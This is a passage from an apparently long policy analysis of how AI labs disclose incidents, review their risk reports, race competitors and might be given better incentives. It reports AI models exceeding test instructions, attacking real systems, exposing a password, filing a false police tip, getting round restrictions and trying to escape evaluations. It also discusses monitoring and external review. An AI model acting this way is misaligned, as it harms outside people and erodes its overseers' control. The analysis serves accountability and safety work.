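Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. To disclose quickly, it used AI for the search and did not review every record in full. The search missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting records to share with METR noticed the gap and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the discovery and a later search of about 481 million records, which found no other incident as serious. By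 9 September the company had notified everyone affected.

The quick search helped the first three organisations, which might otherwise have waited until September. The fourth did wait, though most of its delay came before July, before Anthropic had started looking. If Claude had exposed a password in January, the owner would have had no reason to change it for seven months. Anthropic might also have taken longer to find the case if it had not been preparing records for an outsider.

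Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but limited. It said Claude kept to the exercise it had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what it had done. The company's letter to Congress was milder, blaming "the misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The difference matters to lawmakers because better checks can prevent a faulty connection, but a model that attacks real systems despite signs that they are real needs other remedies.

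The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 attempts at one of its own hacking exercises, and that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its normal practice at the time, and it made the incident public on 4 August. Because a government body had done the testing, Anthropic could not decide when the public would hear about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, together with an independent report.

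### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Most of these incidents harmed technology companies, which have security staff. But in July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

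The police had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had good reason to object, because if a detective had believed the tip, they could have questioned an innocent person or upset a victim's family in that time, and only Anthropic could have explained where the tip came from.

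The delay had no obvious benefit for Anthropic apart from putting off some bad publicity, and it seems more likely that the company failed to notice the incident than that it decided to hide it. Anthropic had been looking for break-ins, and a form sent to a police website does not look like one. A lab's plan can still protect a small public body, but only if the lab looks for the kind of harm such a body would suffer.

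Anthropic added safeguards twice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes software that blocks a model and alerts a human when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should protect outsiders from a repeat even if the software doesn't detect the behaviour.

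### The breach that OpenAI kept private

OpenAI handled a breach differently in 2023. Early that year, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum, The New York Times reported in July 2024. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

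These reasons show that the executives considered losses to customers and partners, who would have had a claim to be told if the hacker had taken their data. The public also had an interest in knowing how well OpenAI protected its technology, but the executives did not disclose the breach publicly. Their silence mainly protected the company from embarrassment, and the FBI lost the chance to check their guess about the hacker.

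OpenAI stayed silent for more than a year after the 2023 incident but disclosed the 2026 incident within a day. The two are hard to compare because only in 2026 had an outside company suffered the damage and announced it. An incident that OpenAI discovered in 2026 and nobody else could have found would be a better test of whether its behavior had changed. The four accounts it disclosed on 28 July come closest, although journalists and rival executives were already pressing it for details by then.

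### Europe asks for explanations

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

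Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. A fine of that size could matter far more to a lab than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. If they are right, people harmed by a model during a test would have less protection than people harmed after its release, even though a stolen password does the same damage in both cases. Investigators could also establish facts that companies have not volunteered, such as who decided to keep a test running and what they knew at the time.

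### METR checks Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to show how likely a catastrophe is. In the August 2026 edition, the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. It had called the risk "very low" in February.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the part of the February edition about AI that automates research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR was criticising the argument for this claim more than the claim itself.

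In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

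Their reason for agreeing that the risk is low gives the public little lasting comfort, because models become more capable every few months. If Anthropic's monitoring is what keeps the risk low, it may keep the next model safe too, but if the current model simply cannot do much damage, someone has to repeat the whole assessment for the next one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither and accepted some embarrassment. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

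The same month, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-like access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). In November, after using extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

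Outside evaluators may also have to rely on judgement, even if they can read every file at a lab. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant, by contrast, can check a company's cash against a bank statement. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that others can judge it too.

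### What may Anthropic leave out?

Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to protect public safety or intellectual property, among other reasons, and these two can be difficult to separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Suppose the missing text explained how ten engineers with an internal model did the work of 40. If it were published, rivals could copy the method, so Anthropic would lose its advantage and dangerous models might arrive sooner. But the public would also learn how fast the technology was moving.

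METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

In July 2026, Anthropic also changed its rules on which staff see the full text, and at least 200 employees now do. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on changes to redaction and to internal review. These employees can object to redactions, which could be a useful check if they include safety researchers who did not write the report and are willing to argue with their managers, but a weak one if they are mostly people whose own work the report praised. Either way, their duty of confidentiality would probably prevent them from telling the public what the redacted passages contain.

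The public version of Anthropic's risk report includes failures that few companies would publish merely to look good. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other unflattering episodes, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The classifier gap also shows that a planned safeguard can fail for a long time without anyone deliberately breaking a promise.

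### Do labs keep voluntary promises?

A few incidents at two companies cannot show how the whole industry treats its commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) attempts a broader test. In 2023 the US government persuaded leading AI companies to make eight promises, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. The researchers turned these promises into a detailed scoring system and graded 16 companies on their public disclosures.

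OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Labs have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so despite the low score for weights, some of those 11 companies probably had decent security and said nothing about it. The study is therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how much they do. Disclosure still matters, because the public has little reason to rely on a promise that only the company can check.

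The pledge that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul is easier to check, since each promised to publish a safety framework. Two signatories, Mistral and the company now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026. They had broken the promise by any ordinary reading, but the pledge gave no one the power to penalise them.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its 2026 index that companies' actions fell short of their rhetoric. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this, although neither company ignored its plan once it had recognised an emergency. They failed earlier, at noticing a problem and taking it seriously. Their published plans are vague about that stage and leave most of the decisions to staff.

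### Can wording reveal a lab's priorities?

A lab's documents do not necessarily show its priorities. In OpenAI's outline of its incident plan, staff consider near the end whether any outreach beyond legally required reports is "advisable". This makes the public look like an afterthought, but a company that cared a great deal about the public might use the same word.

The lab's lawyers may have insisted on the vague wording. Suppose a lab promises in its compliance framework to phone every affected hospital within an hour, and staff reach the last one after 70 minutes. The lab has broken its framework and could face a penalty under SB 53, even though it did nearly everything right. A lawyer would therefore prefer vaguer wording, whatever the lab plans to do. The lab's internal manual would show whether the wording came from legal caution or from the lack of a detailed plan. If the manual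 lists the hospitals' night-time phone numbers, for example, the reason was legal caution.

A lab may also expect governments to protect the public. This is partly reasonable, since a company cannot evacuate a town. But a lab that relied on governments would prepare to reach them quickly, by naming contacts and holding joint exercises. OpenAI did not mention round-the-clock government contacts in its answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey. In the Philadelphia case, the affected party was a public authority, and it still waited about two months.

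Security is the remaining innocent explanation for vague or missing text, but it usually stops applying once a lab has fixed the weakness. OpenAI published technical details in August 2026, after it had told the software's maker about the flaws its models had used. It published nothing after the 2023 breach, although it could have told the public about the break-in without revealing anything the hacker took.

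Labs' budgets would be better evidence of their priorities than their promises are. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to that amount. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring its models' reasoning, but it gave no figure in the announcement. If it published a figure each year, outsiders could see whether the spending continued after the bad publicity ended.

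It would also help to know who can stop an expensive test and whether anyone has done so. On 27 June the staff on call at OpenAI advised against stopping, and the company has since promised clearer rules about who has that power. A formal right to stop a test is only weak evidence that staff would use it, because an engineer may fear for her career if she does. Much stronger evidence would be records showing that junior staff had stopped five major runs in a year, two of them over false alarms, and that nobody had punished them.

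Choices that cost a lab money are the best evidence available now, but they are still open to argument. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, including $500 billion in computing deals, the weakening of its promise to pause, the letter to Congress, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53, its strict filters on biology, the delay of Mythos, its clash with the Department of War, and its gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's examples better.

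Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's examples had been expensive, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several of them. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may make real sacrifices for safety and also spend heavily on building more powerful models. The lists do not show which it would choose if it could do only one.

An expensive decision shows more about whose safety a lab protects when most of the benefit goes to others. OpenAI paused part of its training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The delay was expensive, but it also protected OpenAI, because the models had attacked the company's own systems. Delangue's request for $100 million worth of computing power is a better test, because Hugging Face and other defenders would get most of the benefit and OpenAI would give up capacity it could otherwise use or sell.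 OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, which probably cost it very little.

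## Do these plans encourage labs to race or to hide problems?

A plan that partly protects people from a catastrophe they might cause could also make them more willing to risk one. There is little sign that shelters have had this effect at any AI lab. Competition gives labs a much stronger reason to hurry, and several have made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. Labs also have reasons to hide problems, because the fine for hiding one is small compared with what they could lose by admitting it.

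### Would a shelter make leaders take more risks?

People usually take more risks when they would bear less of the loss. Suppose going faster with a new model is worth 5 units to a lab's leaders, in money, prestige or anything else they value, and raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If they would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, the extra risk adds 10 units to their expected loss, so they wait. If a shelter cuts their loss to 400 units, the extra risk adds only 4, so they go ahead. The public would still lose as much in a catastrophe, which is now more likely.

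With these numbers, the shelter changes the leaders' decision only if they think it would cut their loss by more than half. If they thought it would cut the loss to 400 units in a war but would be useless against a model that had escaped control, and that the two disasters were equally likely, their average loss would be 700 units. The extra risk would then add 7 units to their expected loss, and they would still wait. Sam Altman has said that a bunker would not help if AGI went wrong, so at least one lab leader seems to expect little from such protection.

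Leaders may also care about people outside the shelter. If the public would lose 1 million units in a catastrophe, and leaders give that loss only 1 per cent of the weight they give their own, it adds 10,000 units to what they stand to lose. The 600 units a shelter saves them would hardly matter by comparison. But concern for the public can also be a reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down, but also writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

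Studies of car safety measures give mixed results on whether protection makes people less careful. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers drove less carefully in safer cars, which cancelled out the benefit. In a Munich experiment in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. But in 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign of more careless driving. The comparison with labs is also imperfect, because drivers can learn from experience how well new brakes work, while nobody at a lab can test a shelter in a real catastrophe.

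Limited liability already protects investors financially, and it is much better documented than the bunker Ilya Sutskever talked about. Shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion in damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion, and other people would bear at least $4 trillion. A lab may therefore accept risks that are not worth taking for everyone else, even if its leaders have never thought about a bunker.

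### How competition adds to the risk

A lab that waits may also lose to a rival that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

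A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at enmity 0 it is as good as the team's own. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where ability ranges from 0 to 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
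|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Every team's ability | 52% | 75% | 30% |

In this example, more teams or more enmity between them makes disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader take every precaution.

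Labs can sometimes be safer when they know about one another's progress. At enmity 0.5, two teams that know both teams' abilities are slightly safer than two that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

Shelters make this race more dangerous. Suppose every team's leaders expected to survive a disaster in some comfort, and so valued that outcome at 0.2 instead of 0. By the same method, the chance of disaster for two teams with enmity 1 and no information rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

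Some experimental evidence suggests that trailing competitors take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that players who fell behind were drawn to the unsafe choice. The players weren't risking a real catastrophe, so the experiment cannot show how strong this effect would be at a lab.

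Theorists disagree about whether a bigger disaster would deter racing. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. One possible reason is that a lab that is sure its rival will go ahead might gain little by holding back, since it would suffer the rival's disaster too. A shelter would hardly change that lab's decision, because the lab is already racing. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a 2026 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in that model, which is a reason to let rivals see one another's progress.

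Gan also gives rough estimates for a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the labs were all bound by a single limit on how much computing power each could spend on making models more capable, and they set that limit in their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 per cent.

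In this model, labs hurry because a faster lab has a better chance of winning the commercial prize and bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. Even the slower pace may be too fast for the public, because the labs' joint interests do not include the losses of people outside the industry. The 75 per cent figure comes from another group's worked example and is far higher than most AI researchers' estimates. But with a starting figure of 25 per cent, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 per cent.

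Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities. The older model's result that knowledge raises risk concerns a different kind of information, because teams there learn how far ahead or behind they are, and the gap remains. When labs receive their rivals' discoveries, as in Gan's model, they have no gap to compete over. Gan treats full openness as an ideal because real labs publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals could use what they publish.

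*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition pulls human and AI labour away from safety research and leaves less time to solve the hardest problems. If this is right, it weakens the claim that a careful lab should hurry to make the technology safe first.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy explicitly took competition into account in February 2026, when the company stopped promising to keep its own risks acceptable whatever other labs did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, which no single company can solve alone. It argues that if one lab paused while others trained models with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

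An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic would respond to its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
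| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can show strong safety measures | Risk reduction at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell | Yes, if needed, until it catches up |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which three labs are close together and only two are careful. Nobody has a clear lead, and not all competitors have strong safety measures, so neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. Its promises also depend on having good evidence about its rivals. If a rival keeps its safety work secret, Anthropic may be free to go ahead even though the rival has been careful.

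Gan's model partly supports the collective-action argument. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, so in this model one lab's restraint makes everyone safer, but the improvement is only 27 per cent of what a common rule would bring. Anthropic fears that its absence would leave less careful labs in charge. This fear cannot be tested in Gan's model, because all the labs in it are equally careful.

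GovAI notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to start from strict protections that it could relax if others were careless, but for future, more capable models it now starts from weaker ones and adds more if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

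GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after a closer look, because it seemed better to them for Anthropic to abandon a promise openly than to leave in place one it would not keep, and because Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's later calls for legislation partly answer that criticism.

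Anthropic's other reasons were that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous and that US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The company also cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that no company could currently meet the strictest security standard for model weights without government help. RAND's judgement is a good reason for dropping a promise to meet that standard, but a weaker one for dropping a promise to pause, since a company can stop training a model without help.

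If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, but the people who approve the report are all connected to Anthropic.

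OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, where it said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective matters because, without it, labs could keep lowering their standards to match one another until none had good protections, and all could still say they had followed their policies.

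OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the race model, this would help by reducing the number of teams and the enmity between them. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it's hard to imagine a company with many investors concluding that its main competitor deserved its help.

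### Who has offered to slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of several labs said publicly that they would accept a slower pace. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours.

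Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not slow anything down. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in could take over much of the internet. A lab that expects this has a strong reason to act before its competitors agree.

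Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said the company could address safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Elon Musk also agreed that development should slow down. A few days after the essay, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that other people in technology were less keen.

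Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted similar accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The leading lab does gain if every lab slows down and keeps its place. But a common speed limit could make the public safer, and regulators could set it at a level that does not suit Anthropic.

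On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. But in Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs also do more capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent.

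Anthropic went further on 30 November. After training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported the delay. Anthropic took both measures without waiting for its rivals, so the measures are better evidence of its intentions than the September statement.

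The proposed waits are also short. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when it should stop. He assumed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Over six generations, a 14-day wait would add 84 days, and a 90-day wait about a year and a half. The actual delay could be shorter, because older models and human researchers can continue research during the wait.

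Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His argument about authoritarian states resembles a competitor clause for countries and has the same weakness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

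### Does it pay to admit a problem?

California's SB 53 gives labs only a weak financial reason to be honest. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion.

Suppose a lab has to report an incident to the state and expects this to cost it $20 million by delaying a release. If it stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone else will reveal the incident and the lab will be fined $1 million, so the expected fine is only $300,000. But if exposure would also cost the lab $100 million in lost business, the expected cost of silence rises to about $30 million, and reporting is cheaper. If the chance of exposure were only 10 per cent, silence would be cheaper again, at about $10 million.

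The fine therefore does less to deter a lab from hiding an incident than the chance that someone outside its control will find out. OpenAI had little to gain from silence once Hugging Face had announced the break-in. But an incident that harms nobody outside the lab is much easier to hide, and whistleblower protections cover only some of the staff who might reveal it.

Lawsuits can also discourage honesty, because a victim's lawyer may use a frank report as evidence of negligence. US courts reduce this problem slightly by barring lawyers from using a company's later repairs to prove it was negligent. But this rule does not necessarily cover a report that explains what went wrong.

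Medicine provides some evidence that openness can reduce lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation when it was at fault. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported that lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. The result also may not carry over to AI labs, because a hospital's mistake usually harms one patient, whereas a lab may face thousands of claims after a single failure.

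A lab may also fear that publishing information will help its rivals. If it publishes how an AI agent escaped from a test, a rival can fix the same weakness, which makes everyone safer. Publishing a faster training method would speed rivals up, and Anthropic cited this kind of danger when it redacted METR's findings. Announcing that the lab is six months from a breakthrough could be worse, because rivals would learn that they are in a close race without learning how to make it safer. The risk of speeding up rivals is a good reason to redact some facts about speed, but it does not justify hiding safety failures.

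Racing makes secrecy more likely and public debate about the risks harder, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Even a lab that publishes a great deal still decides what to disclose. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

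Strict promises can discourage honesty in another way. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Anthropic reports that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models existed by the time those studies finished. It says it applied the stronger protections anyway when it was unsure. That is to its credit, but the temptation not to declare a crossing would have grown with the cost of the next set of protections.

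The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that the risk is high, because it can do so without having to stop. Its public reports may be more honest as a result but have fewer consequences. As GovAI argues, a pause would have been a credible alarm that pushed others to act, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but still defends the release will not cause the same reaction.

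### What could change the incentives?

Making labs pay for the harm they cause would have the opposite effect to a shelter, because they would bear more of the public's loss. Insurers could help by charging careless companies more. Many large American employers pay higher premiums for workers' compensation insurance when more of their workers are injured. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that job deaths would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. But insurers know a lot about falls and machine accidents, which happen every day, and almost nothing about AI catastrophes. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one.

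The US nuclear industry has an arrangement that might suit rare disasters better. Each reactor's owner must buy private insurance, and all owners must contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. This gives every company a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. A similar pool for AI labs would give each lab a reason to inspect the others. It would also spread the cost of one lab's carelessness, so it would need inspectors who could expel or charge a dangerous member. Regulators were tightening their own rules while the nuclear pool operated, so it is hard to tell how much the pool has improved safety.

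A smaller prize for winning could also slow the race. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's main scenario, halving the share of the prize that labs compete for cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Both analyses are theoretical, and labs might resist a promise large enough to slow the race. The 5 per cent of its stock that Anthropic has given to a public benefit fund is probably too little to change how fast it wants to develop AI.

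The evidence for independent reporting is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their work. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

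AI labs are some way from this arrangement. Anthropic promises that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports will have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, but Anthropic still selects them. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large labs, which would give them less reason to worry about being invited back. Better incentives would not remove every disagreement, because measuring how dangerous a model is will remain harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

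Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to ABC News that AI companies should judge success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. Aviation also offers a model for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally does not fine them or suspend their licence. The system has collected a huge number of reports, which is good evidence that protection encourages people to report, although it is hard to count the accidents it has prevented.

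California could offer labs something similar by reducing the penalty for an incident they report within a few days and raising it sharply for one they hide. The lower penalty should not apply to deliberate or reckless conduct, and victims should still be able to sue. Otherwise a lab could run a dangerous test, report the damage promptly and face only a reduced penalty.

Labs may need another safe harbour, this one from antitrust law, to slow down together. Altman thinks OpenAI can start without one, while Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A narrow exemption could let labs agree to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, as long as a regulator could check that they waited and had not also agreed on prices.
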